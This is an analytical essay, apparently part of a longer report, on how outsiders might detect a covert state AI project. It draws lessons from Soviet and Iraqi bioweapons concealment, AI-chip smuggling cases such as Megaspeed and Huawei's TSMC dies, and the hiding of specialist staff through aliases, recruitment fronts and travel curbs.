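Western expectations made the cover more effective. Davis, who worked on the subject for the British government, writes that Western states closed intelligence desks and cut budgets after the United States gave up its own biological weapons in 1969. Many officials also assumed that a country with nuclear weapons would have no use for biological ones. Analysts therefore began by thinking a Soviet program very unlikely, and before 1989 each piece of evidence had a possible innocent explanation.

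### What the defectors and visitors added

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Most accounts say October, though Zilinskas's 2016 history says March. US reports in the 1980s had identified at least seven military facilities in the programme, but it had between 40 and 50 facilities in total, most of them nominally civilian. Pasechnik could explain what the civilian institutes were for, which had not been clear from photographs or published papers.

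British intelligence spent years questioning Pasechnik, and a newspaper first identified him in 1994. People relying on open sources therefore learned about the programme later, mainly from the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, who admitted in 1992 that it had violated the treaty.

After the defection, Britain and the United States pressed for access, and in January 1991 a joint team visited four Biopreparat sites. The Soviet defence ministry refused to open any of its own. Alibek, who escorted the visitors, later said that staff had removed incriminating equipment and that he had ordered two of the institutes completely disinfected. The hosts also wasted time with slow drives, long speeches and large lunches. At Obolensk, a bacterial research centre, the director warned that anyone entering certain laboratories might have to spend two weeks in quarantine, although the disinfected rooms posed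 no danger.

The visitors were not fooled. Davis, who led the British group, produced a map and asked to see a building that contained a new explosive test chamber. Alibek assumed the map came from satellite photographs, because Pasechnik could not have known about the chamber. Davis shone a torch around a dark room there and saw dents in the walls, which he took for marks of explosions. His guide blamed hammers used to fit the door, forgetting the agreed answer that the explosions tested defences against biological attack.

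During this and later visits, which continued until 1994, the teams also saw special milling equipment, aerosol test chambers, and safety barriers too elaborate for the research their hosts described. Cleaning had removed the microbes, but the buildings still did not fit the cover story well.

Insiders also make mistakes. Alibek, who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that the Soviet leadership had decided in 1988 to arm SS-18 intercontinental missiles with disease agents. CISSM's slides reject this claim, noting that he did not make it in his debriefings and that US intelligence does not believe such a weapon existed. US officials also thought he overstated Soviet production, although Western visitors to Stepnogorsk later found enormous capacity. His account of the 1991 visits is stronger evidence than his claims about military plans because it is first-hand.

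The programme was so compartmentalised that defectors could describe only their own part of it. Nearly all of them came from Biopreparat, and the defence ministry's institutes have never admitted foreign inspectors, so the work of those institutes remains largely unknown.

### Al Hakam and the growth media

Iraq's programme was much smaller, with about 500 staff, but UN inspectors exposed it within five years of the 1991 Gulf War. Unlike Western governments in the 1980s, the inspectors could enter buildings, question staff and return.

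Iraq built Al Hakam in the desert south of Baghdad in 1988 to produce biological weapons. Before the 1991 Gulf War, according to Davis, the country made about 380,000 litres of botulinum toxin and 84,250 litres of anthrax spores, measured before concentration. Al Hakam was isolated, guarded and laid out like Iraq's main chemical weapons complex, but intelligence agencies had not identified it, and coalition aircraft did not bomb it during the war. They did destroy a baby-milk factory that had no part in the programme.

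In April 1991 Saddam Hussein approved a new cover for Al Hakam as a plant making biopesticides and single-cell protein, a microbial product used in animal feed. From 1992 the plant did produce about 40 tonnes of biopesticide a year, though farmers disliked having to sprinkle it by hand on individual plants. Smithson adds that the work taught the staff how to dry anthrax. The civilian product served as cover and preserved skills that the weapons programme would need if it restarted.

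Iraq's purchases were harder to explain. In 1988 it had bought about 40 tonnes of growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow microbes, from the British company Oxoid. The Ministry of Health was the supposed end user, but the media went to the weapons scientists. Hospitals do use growth media to identify infections, so the story was plausible as long as nobody looked at the quantity. Inspectors can test a story like this with simple accounting:

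Unexplained amount = amount imported − amount still in store − documented use

A false label on one shipment is much easier to maintain than a false account of where missing material went. To account for the missing material, a concealer has to produce it or forge records of enough hospital tests to have used it up. The forged records must agree with the number of patients, the size of the laboratories and what their staff remember.

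Some inspectors from the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) thought from the first biological inspection that Iraq was lying. In 1995 their evidence forced Iraq to admit that it had produced biological agents. Inspections were not the only source of what the world learned that year, because in August Hussein Kamal, Saddam's son-in-law, who had run the programme, fled to Jordan with some of its secrets. UNSCOM destroyed Al Hakam in 1996.

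The inspections also improved image analysis. US photo interpreters at first objected when inspectors' findings contradicted their conclusions. UNSCOM's head then arranged for both groups to study the pictures together, and the interpretations became more accurate.

Governments later made the opposite mistake, inferring an active weapons programme from evidence of capacity. In 2002 the British government argued in a dossier that Iraq could make biological agents "within weeks using its legitimate bio-technology facilities", and US intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq's biological weapons programme was active. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found that it was not. Any country with a modern drug industry could probably make some biological agents, so having the equipment is weak evidence of a weapons programme.

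### A cover that needs no false product

This problem is more severe in AI because a data center can switch between civilian and military work far more easily than a pesticide plant can. The same engineers can use the same chips in the same building to train a commercial chatbot one week and a military planning model the next.

A covert project could therefore hide behind a description that is entirely true. If an operator secretly used a tenth of a commercial data centre the size of Huawei's at Horinger to train military AI, the project would have about 8,100 H100-equivalents. The cooling fans, electricity supply and chip purchases could all look the same as they would without the project. The civilian services could also look the same if the operator had spare capacity or told customers that the data centre was full.

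An analyst should therefore take little reassurance from evidence that a site has real customers. Biopreparat also made real vaccines, and outsiders could infer little from them about its institutes' other work.

Ties to the armed forces are also weak evidence of a covert project. China openly promotes military-civil fusion, a policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between civilian industry and the military. Western armed forces also buy commercial AI and cloud computing. To use invented figures, if 60% of large AI companies without a covert project had some military contract or research partner, compared with 90% of those hosting a covert project, finding such a tie would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. Treating every tie as proof of a secret programme would repeat the mistake of 2002.

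A civilian cover disguises the purpose of an activity much better than its scale, so its usefulness depends on what a state is trying to hide. If an agreement banned only military AI training, a state could call a forbidden project commercial, and outsiders would have little to check. A commercial label would not help if the agreement limited the size of every training run, because a civilian run above the limit would also be a violation. The state would have to hide the computing itself or make one large run look like several small ones.

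### Where the comparison with biology fails

A large AI project is much easier to find than a biological weapons project. Smithson notes that biological weapons facilities have few distinctive outward signs. A site like Horinger has cooling towers and uses a lot of power, so a state could hardly pass it off as a drug factory. The state could still claim that the data centre served some other purpose, so power use is good evidence of large-scale computing but poor evidence of what the computing is for.

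AI also depends on a more concentrated supply chain than biological weapons do, because very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Iraq could not buy large fermenters abroad for Al Hakam, so it took equipment from a vaccine plant and a protein plant. When it had trouble importing growth media in 1990, it learned to make its own from cheap local ingredients. A country that loses access to advanced chips can't improvise a substitute in the same way, so accounting for chips is more practical than accounting for most biological equipment.

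But accounting for chips would not reveal a change of use the way accounting for growth media can. Microbes consume the media, leaving a shortfall that someone has to explain, whereas training a military model does not use up chips. An inspector who found no chips missing would know that none had been moved to a secret site, but not what they had been computing.

A commercial AI project would also find it harder to keep a secret for as long as Biopreparat did, because its engineers change employers, often post their careers online and talk to former colleagues. Soviet bioweapons scientists lived in closed cities, and only a few trusted ones could travel abroad. Iraq made its scientists sign a document accepting execution if they revealed the programme's progress. A state could reduce the risk of leaks by moving a small team out of industry, though their disappearance might attract notice.

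Staff turnover helps outsiders only if the people who leave know what the computers were used for. More than 99% of Vector's staff lacked the highest clearance, and the Soviet state had to work hard to keep them uninformed. A cloud company can keep its technicians similarly uninformed through ordinary customer confidentiality, because they can run the machines without knowing what a customer is training.

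## Front companies, shell buyers and false end users

A covert project needs chips, and if export controls forbid the sale, the buyer has to hide who they are for. It may use a front company, whose visible business hides who controls it or what its purchases are for. Such companies can also recruit staff, but in the best-documented cases they buy equipment.

The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan supplied nuclear weapons programmes through a network of front companies. In October 2003 the BBC China, a German-owned ship, was carrying uranium centrifuge parts to Libya when Western governments had it diverted to the Italian port of Taranto. A Malaysian engineering firm had made the parts under a real contract with a trading company in Dubai. The firm said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry, but that end user was false.

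### The route and the records it leaves

US prosecutors describe a similar route for AI chips. A company with a harmless-sounding name buys the hardware, the paperwork names an end user that never takes delivery, and a broker in South-East Asia redirects the shipment to China. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) finds this pattern in all four cases, which prosecutors filed between November 2025 and October 2026. Each stage leaves a record, but different people hold the records.

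| Stage | Record | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| A company with a harmless name places the order | Registration, officers, address, accounts | The company registry, often open to the public |
| Paperwork names a false end user | Order, end-user statement, any licence application | The seller and the licensing authority |
| A broker redirects the shipment | Export and import entries | Customs in each country on the route; data firms sell some entries |
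| The real buyer pays | Bank transfers | The banks, which disclose them to investigators with legal powers |
| The goods arrive | Tenders, contracts, loan filings, serial numbers | The end user, its lender and its government |

Even a police force may see only part of the chain. Singapore has been investigating servers that companies bought and exported through its territory to Malaysia, possibly for delivery somewhere else. In March 2025 its home affairs minister said "we have no visibility beyond our borders" (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of media conference with Mr K Shanmugam*). Singapore asked other governments for their records. It also wanted information from the American server maker Super Micro, but the ministry says in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that the company gave only limited cooperation. Super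 Micro has said that it works closely with authorities to combat diversion.

A site visit is a cheap way to check a registry entry. When New York Times reporters went to the addresses of two Chinese companies with US approval to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, they found empty offices, and the buildings' receptionists did not know the companies. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* adds that the companies' executives often had links to other firms under US sanctions for supplying China's military. An empty office alone is weak evidence, because many legitimate holding companies have no staff at their registered address, but it is stronger evidence when the company is about to receive thousands of kilograms of servers. Since both companies had approval, a licence does not guarantee that anyone has checked the end user in person.

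### The American prosecutions

The oldest of the four cases, which a Florida court unsealed in November 2025, concerns Janford Realtor, a Tampa company whose name suggests a property business. Prosecutors say the people behind it received $3.89 million from Chinese accounts and exported 400 Nvidia A100 chips through Malaysia and Thailand. Investigators stopped a shipment of 50 H200 chips before it left. In the second case, in Houston, prosecutors say Hao Global had almost no assets or premises, yet moved about $160 million of hardware under labels such as "adapter modules".

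The later cases are larger. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men with ties to Super Micro over the sale of $2.5 billion worth of servers to a South-East Asian intermediary, which allegedly forwarded $510 million worth to China. In October they charged a man at Earthmade Computer, in Los Angeles, with sending $300 million worth of servers to China through Kuala Lumpur.

Those sums add up to Faisal's total of about $974 million, although the Tampa figure is money received and the others are values of hardware. The Super Micro case accounts for more than half of the total. Epoch AI summarises that case as the diversion of $2.5 billion in chips to a pass-through company, and using that figure would raise the total to almost $3 billion. The $2.5 billion covers everything the intermediary bought, not only what prosecutors say it sent to China.

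Prosecutors have charged eleven people across the four cases, and two have pleaded guilty. Faisal reports only charges for the other nine, so most of the $974 million is still only alleged.

Open-source analysts could have noticed some of this earlier. Anyone who compared the company registry with a customs entry could have seen that an estate agent was exporting processors, which is suspicious. But only the banks and, later, investigators could see the payments from China, and outsiders learned about most of the route only from the indictment.

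### What C4ADS found in public records

C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, looked for diverted chips by combining Chinese government records, South-East Asian trade data and company records. Its report, *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), identifies three ways restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China.

The first method is direct purchase. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. They often included the chips in much larger orders and bought from resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) gives the example of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute that bought four A100s for a "communications management platform" from a supplier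 that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.

The contract named the institute, so the end user was not false at this stage. Chinese public bodies had little reason to hide the purchase from their own government, which had not banned the chips, and that is why C4ADS could find the contracts. But the contracts do not show when the chips entered China. The United States has restricted the A100 since October 2022, and a reseller could have been selling stock imported before then.

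C4ADS also says that most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. Such ties are weak evidence here too. One of the group's examples is Shanghai Maritime University, which sought two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely. The university has supplied a state shipbuilder's design institute, but a maritime university might well want the hardware for the stated purpose.

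C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each. That total is less than 1.5% of the value in the four American cases.

Kondi considers the findings almost certainly an undercount and gives good reasons for it. The procurement records cover about six months, and C4ADS counted only chips that documents explicitly mention. Some tenders avoid the name. Late in 2025, seven Chinese institutions asked for "domestic chips" with 141 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes a second. According to Live in the Future's *Chinese Universities Ordered 'Domestic' AI Chips*, only Nvidia's H200 matches those figures. A search for "Nvidia" or "H200" would miss such a tender, although an analyst who searched for the specifications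 would find it. (A tender shows what the buyer wanted, and the chips may never have arrived.)

Kondi also argues, less convincingly, that because some cases surface in open records, the problem must extend beyond them. We can't infer much from finding 56 chips about how many others exist unless we know what share of purchases the records capture. If they captured nearly all purchases, the true number would be close to 56. The narrow window and the literal search are better reasons to think the share was smaller.

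C4ADS did a similar review for the New York Times in 2024, examining more than 100,000 procurement documents and identifying 12 state-affiliated buyers. Chinese institutions were still naming restricted chips in their contracts more than a year after that story appeared, so procurement documents remained a usable source despite the publicity.

### Megaspeed's missing count

The third route C4ADS describes is hidden ownership. Its main example is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. Kondi says only that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. Importing the chips into Malaysia, where the company rents data centre space, is not in itself diversion.

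Company filings show that Megaspeed has an unusual history. According to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), it registered in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023. Its owner, Swiftdata, was set up only in October 2023 and has the same two officers. Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a reprint from Bloomberg, reports that Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days of its creation, apparently counting from the name change. Cheong and Lim (2025), in *The Megaspeed Mystery*, checked the address of another company owned by the Singaporean behind Megaspeed and found a co-working space with no record of that company.

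All this would fit a front company, but much of it would also fit a start-up in a boom, when cloud firms can grow very fast on borrowed money. Accounting for the chips, as UN inspectors did for Iraq's growth media, is a better test. Epoch AI says Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed imported tens of thousands more chips than can be accounted for in its Malaysian data centres.

Nvidia disputed this. In November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its checks had found everything where it should be. In December it said it had since visited more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips they held. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia told Washington it had visited said they had no Megaspeed hardware (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Bloomberg also found that Nvidia had told US officials its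 hardware partners had sold Megaspeed 50,000 fewer chips than they actually had.

The second number measures an error in a list of sales and does not mean that 50,000 chips went to China. The error matters because an inspector working from an incomplete list can find every chip on it and still not notice that others are missing.

Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, that November. Both can be true if another company supplied the chips, since server makers sell Nvidia's chips inside their own machines. This suggests that a chip designer's ban has limited effect if it covers only the designer's own sales.

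Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) quotes a December 2025 statement in which the company said that six months of reviews by the US Commerce Department, a Malaysian ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of violations. Megaspeed has since hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A full count by serial number would be much stronger evidence than the earlier visits if outsiders could check it against the import records.

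Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is leading a criminal inquiry, and the Commerce Department put the company on its trade blacklist in November 2026. Singapore is also still investigating Megaspeed and six people. In February 2026, Singapore police concluded that they had too little evidence to establish an offence by Alice Huang, the former chief executive, but warned her for knowingly giving them inaccurate information to play down her role. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025 (Constantin, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*, 2026).

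Singapore has charged four people and four other companies over server purchases. The Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026) lists fraud and money laundering among the alleged offences. Reuters describes the case against the four people as unrelated to Megaspeed.

### Serial numbers in loan files

The most specific evidence of restricted chips in China came from lenders. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that the company Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as security for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). The loan filing gave the rack's serial number and its location, a Shanghai data centre with links to Alice Huang. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg entered the serial number in a public warranty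 database and learned that the Taiwanese firm Gigabyte had built the rack.

The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) notes that a rack of these chips is two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to Alice Huang, once claimed that such systems were too big to smuggle.

The pledged rack appears to exist. A borrower could invent a serial number, but it would be unlikely to match a real rack, and Gigabyte later accounted for this one. The company first declined to name its customer, then said the rack was a licensed sample it had shipped to Malaysia in late 2025, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). How the rack got from there to Shanghai is unconfirmed. Shuoyao described its ties to Megaspeed as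 "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation".

The New York Times then applied the method to hundreds of pages of filings with China's central bank. Its report, published in The Straits Times as *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026), traced nearly 400 servers to three companies with ties to Alice Huang and her family. Most contained H100 or H200 chips, and 28 had Blackwells. The filings listed "AI high-performance servers" by serial number without naming Nvidia, and reporters looked up the numbers on the websites of Super Micro and Gigabyte.

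Super Micro said it does no business with the companies involved. That may be true even if it built the servers, because such machines often pass through several distributors. Gigabyte said it was looking into the matter. Nvidia did not respond to the newspaper, but Jensen Huang told Congress that the company had sold no restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them. Alice Huang could not be reached.

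It is harder to judge whether the H200s were sold legally than the Blackwells, because the United States has allowed sales of the H200 to China since December 2025. An H200 that arrived in 2026 might be legal. But many of the filings predate that decision, so the servers in those filings were probably not sold legally.

Reuters had examined similar records a week earlier and found up to $270 million of servers, but it did not claim that they held banned chips. The records do not establish whether they did, or when the servers entered China, according to China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026). Many of the servers were at the same Shanghai complex, which a Tencent partnership originally developed. Tencent said it had never owned or run the site and had no dealings with Megaspeed. The three news organisations used the same kind of filing, so some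 servers may appear in more than one report and the totals should not be added together.

Lenders need to know exactly which machines they can seize if a borrower fails to pay. A company that wants to borrow against its servers therefore has a reason to identify them accurately, even if someone earlier in the supply chain lied about where they were going. The company could avoid revealing this information by paying in cash, but a rack that costs millions of dollars is hard to buy without credit.

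### Huawei's foreign-made dies

A false end user can also place an order with a factory. Since 2020, US rules have barred TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, from making them for Huawei. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, found a TSMC die (the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits) inside Huawei's Ascend 910B. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching chip. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, but the United States added it to the entity list in January 2025.

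If the dies reached Huawei through Sophgo, the company was good cover because it did design chips, and chip designers without their own factories routinely order from TSMC. Nothing in the company registry would have looked odd. The evidence came from the product, where the silicon could still be identified as TSMC's.

The affair also distorted estimates of China's own chipmaking. Analysts had taken the Ascend as a guide to what SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could produce. The number of working dies from a factory is:

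Working dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield

Yield is the share of dies that work. Suppose, with invented figures, that SMIC processes 10,000 wafers with room for 60 dies each, and analysts estimate that Huawei's products contain 450,000 dies. If all of them came from SMIC, its yield would be a respectable 75%. If 300,000 came from TSMC, SMIC would have made only 150,000, and its yield would be 25%.

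An analyst who started from the factory and knew that SMIC's yield was 25% would make the opposite mistake, expecting 150,000 dies and missing two-thirds of what Huawei had. The same hidden purchase can thus lead analysts to overestimate how good China's factories are and underestimate its stock of computing power. It also makes forecasting harder, because Huawei's output could fall when the foreign dies ran out even if SMIC was improving.

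### The cases nobody has found

The cases here are a biased sample because all of them were discovered. They probably over-represent careless buyers, purchases by companies that needed loans, and routes that touch the United States, where prosecutors can demand bank records.

With two independent ways of finding cases, analysts can estimate how many both have missed:

Estimated total = found by first method × found by second method ÷ found by both

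Suppose court cases reveal 20 smuggling routes and trade data reveal 50, with 5 in both. Court cases have then revealed one in ten of the routes in the trade data. If they reveal the same share of all routes, the total is 200, of which 135 remain unknown. But smugglers careful enough to escape detection by one method will often escape the other, so the two lists overlap more than they would by chance and the estimate is too low.

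Epoch AI estimates the total computing power smuggled into China by running simulations on evidence of how chips leave the legitimate supply chain and of how many vendors in China resell them and in what volumes. The resale evidence can include chips whose departure nobody noticed. It would miss chips that went directly to a state laboratory, so it is a better guide to the commercial black market than to a covert project.

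Known cases also tend to be old. Reuters found leases for as many as 512 servers, dated from May to December 2024, about two years before its report. Even when a purchase leaves a public record, the record may not be found until much later, so an analyst estimating China's computing power today may be missing the most recent purchases.

The Sophgo case came to light because Huawei sold its processors and TechInsights could get one and take it apart. That teardown would not have been possible if the same dies had gone only into a guarded military data centre.

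## Hidden staff, job titles and recruitment fronts

A covert AI project needs specialists as well as chips. Most of these specialists had careers before the project began, with published papers, former colleagues and often an online profile, so its organizers have to hide the specialists' current work from people who already know their skills.

The mildest method is a vague job title. OpenAI and Anthropic call many of their researchers and engineers "member of technical staff", which gives outsiders almost no idea what a person does. Many firms with nothing to hide use such titles, so they are hardly evidence of concealment. Organisations with more at stake have advertised jobs through another company, given staff false names and stopped them from travelling.

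### The Manhattan Project's post-office box

During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, gathered many of its physicists at Los Alamos, an isolated laboratory in New Mexico. They shared one postal address, P.O. Box 1663 in Santa Fe, which also appeared on the birth certificates of babies born there. The most famous scientists used false names, such as Nicholas Baker for Niels Bohr and Henry Farmer for Enrico Fermi.

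These measures hid the laboratory's location and work better than they hid the scientists' departures. Colleagues at Princeton or Berkeley could see who had left. Radar research was also drawing physicists away from universities, so a single absence suggested only war work, but a list of those missing would have included a striking number of nuclear physicists. The shared box number revealed nothing about the laboratory, but anyone who saw it on letters from two missing scientists would know that they were probably in the same place. The measures also gave no protection against Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union.

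### False names in Shenzhen

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. These machines use ultraviolet light to etch very fine circuits onto silicon. Factories need them to make the most advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. The Chinese prototype could generate the light but had not yet produced a working chip.

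Former ASML engineers built it. One veteran received a generous signing bonus and, to his surprise, an identity card in a false name. Inside, he recognised other former ASML colleagues who also had aliases, and he was told to use their false names at work. A second source independently confirmed the false cards and said that they hid recruits' identities from other workers in the building, so a junior technician who talked could not have said whom he worked for. Aliases work badly among the veterans, however, because few people have experience with EUV machines and many of them have worked for the same company.

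Nobody outside the compound was supposed to know that the recruits were there or what they were building, so under that rule they could not keep truthful public profiles. Huawei, which coordinates much of the wider effort, also keeps its semiconductor teams isolated from one another. Team members often sleep at work during the week, and those on more sensitive tasks have restricted phone access.

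The project particularly sought Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired from ASML. According to Reuters, they know the technology and face fewer professional constraints than current employees. Their silence also attracts little attention, because few people expect a retired engineer to publish, attend conferences or update a profile. European privacy laws limit how far ASML can track former employees.

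The story came out because insiders talked. Two people with knowledge of the project described the prototype, and other sources supplied further details. Reporters also found several public records that fitted the account:

- Government policy documents described a drive, begun in 2019, to recruit chip experts working abroad. Even the lowest signing bonuses were worth between $420,000 and $700,000, and recruits also got help with buying a home.
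- An optics institute in Changchun advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers with doctorates.
- A Shanghai team under Lin Nan, once ASML's head of light source technology, had filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.
- Auction listings showed older ASML equipment on sale in China as recently as October 2025.

From these records alone, an analyst could have concluded that China was spending heavily on EUV research and had hired at least one leading expert from ASML, but not that a prototype was running in Shenzhen. In April 2025, when the prototype was already complete according to Reuters, ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop such technology, and no public information at the time contradicted him.

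The claims about the prototype rest on anonymous sources, and neither Huawei nor the Chinese authorities responded to them. Insiders can exaggerate their achievements, but these sources were probably not trying to impress foreigners. They called the machine crude and many times larger than ASML's, and they thought 2030 was a more realistic date for working chips than the government's target of 2028.

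### Taiwan's disguised employers

A recruiter can't hide completely, because candidates have to hear about the job. Taiwan, home to many of the world's best chip engineers, requires Chinese companies to get approval before they recruit there. Taiwanese investigators accuse some Chinese companies of avoiding this requirement by pretending to be from somewhere else.

*Taiwan says China's SMIC suspected of illegally luring tech workers* (Blanchard, 2025) reports that the Investigation Bureau of Taiwan's justice ministry raided 11 companies in March 2025. The bureau sent 180 people to search 34 premises and interviewed 90 people. The best-known target was the chipmaker SMIC. The bureau says SMIC set up a subsidiary in Hsinchu county, near Taiwan's main semiconductor hub, and passed it off as a Samoan company to hire engineers. SMIC did not immediately respond, and the bureau gave few other details.

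The Asia Business Daily's *Eleven Chinese Companies Identified for Illegally Recruiting R&D Talent from Taiwan*, which draws on Taiwanese media, instead places the parent company in American Samoa and dates the disguise to 2010. If that date is right, it lasted about 15 years before the authorities exposed it. Other companies posed as Taiwanese, according to heise online's *China is said to have illegally poached chip engineers for many years*.

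The companies reportedly offered high salaries on ordinary Taiwanese job platforms, where anyone could read the adverts. The adverts were false about the company's identity, but most of their content had to be true. The companies needed to describe the skills accurately to attract the right people, and to show the pay to tempt engineers away from good employers. An analyst who collected these adverts could have seen which skills a company was hiring for and roughly where, without knowing that the company was Chinese.

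Exposing the buyers took an agency with legal powers. The bureau set up a task force in 2020 and had investigated more than 100 cases by the time of the 2025 raids. However, searches and interviews do not prove guilt, and the SMIC case was still an accusation when the bureau announced it.

The practice seems to have continued. Taipei Times' *Chinese tech firms probed for illegal operation in Taiwan* (2025) reported that in August 2025 the bureau was investigating 16 Chinese technology companies for opening offices and hiring staff illegally. Lee, writing for Reuters, described another sweep in March 2026. It is easy to confuse with the one a year earlier because both involved 11 companies and 90 people, but the 2026 sweep covered 49 locations, and Taipei Times (2026) lists different companies among its targets, including Yeestor Microelectronics and SG Micro. The growing number of cases may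 mean that poaching is increasing, or only that Taiwan is investigating it more actively.

### Travel limits on Chinese AI researchers

China also restricts the movements of its own experts. DeepSeek was the first AI company in the news for this. Within weeks of its R1 model making it famous in early 2025, its executives had forbidden some research staff to travel abroad freely, according to The Information's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*. The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* adds that it was unclear how many of the company's roughly 130 employees the restriction covered, or whether the order came from the government.

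By May 2026, Chinese government agencies required certain people at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad, according to ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Officials choose these founders, executives and researchers by their importance to the country rather than by seniority alone. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that employers also ask top engineers to hand over their passports, on the grounds that their work may give them access to state or commercial secrets.

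In September China extended the approval rule to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) notes that this is not an outright ban and may not apply to the families of everyone on the list.

A separate regulation took effect on 15 September. It lets the authorities stop citizens from leaving China if they break the rules on importing and exporting technology, or endanger "industrial or technological security". AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) quotes Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, who says outsiders will learn how broadly China applies these powers only once there are cases.

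The travel curbs are reportedly meant to stop know-how from leaving the country, and nothing in these reports suggests that they protect a covert AI project. However, they still make such a project harder to find. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of leading researchers miss a given foreign conference for ordinary reasons, compared with 95% of those working on a covert project. An absence then has a likelihood ratio of about 3 in favour of covert work. If travel limits keep 80% of ordinary researchers at home, the ratio drops to about 1.2, and an absence is almost no evidence of covert work.

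The list of people who need permission to travel could reveal whose work officials consider important. Outsiders learn little from seeing DeepSeek's founder on it, because they already know he matters. They would learn more if a little-known engineer suddenly needed permission to take a holiday, because that would suggest that officials know of something important in her work that outsiders do not. But an analyst would usually have to hear about the restriction from the engineer or a friend.

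Few foreigners can notice such things from inside. The New York Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, one person in China had moved the other way.

### Contracts and code names in the West

Western companies restrict what employees say far more than where they go next. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and its paperwork allowed it to cancel the vested equity of anyone who refused. It dropped the terms after they became public and said it had never taken anyone's equity away. Even if the terms silenced a former employee, outsiders could still see that she had worked there and where she went next.

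Code names also hide what a project involves more than the fact that it exists. OpenAI used the name Strawberry for a project on models that reason at length before answering. The press knew the name by July 2024, two months before the company released the project's first model, o1-preview. Once a code name leaks, it helps outsiders connect rumours about the same project.

Confidentiality agreements are also hard to enforce once an employee has moved abroad. ASML's staff sign them, and in 2019 the company won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. Reuters found from court documents that he filed for bankruptcy and continues to operate in Beijing with government support. A state can keep its citizens quiet more effectively by controlling their passports than a company can with a court order, although the Shenzhen leak shows that even strict secrecy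 can fail.

### What remains when the titles are false

A false job title disguises a person's current work, but her earlier publications and jobs remain on record. Analysts can list people who once published on a subject or worked for a particular company, then look for those whose public record stops.

Checking co-authors makes the search more powerful, since a research team that moves to a secret project may stop publishing all at once. But it is easy to exaggerate this evidence. If each member of a five-person team has a 5% chance of dropping out of public research in any year, and they decide independently, the chance of all five leaving in the same year is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. But colleagues often leave together for innocent reasons. If start-ups or ordinary companies hire away one such team in 50 each year and tell it to stop publishing, the chance is at least 2%.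 An analyst who used the first figure would therefore mistake many ordinary departures for secret projects.

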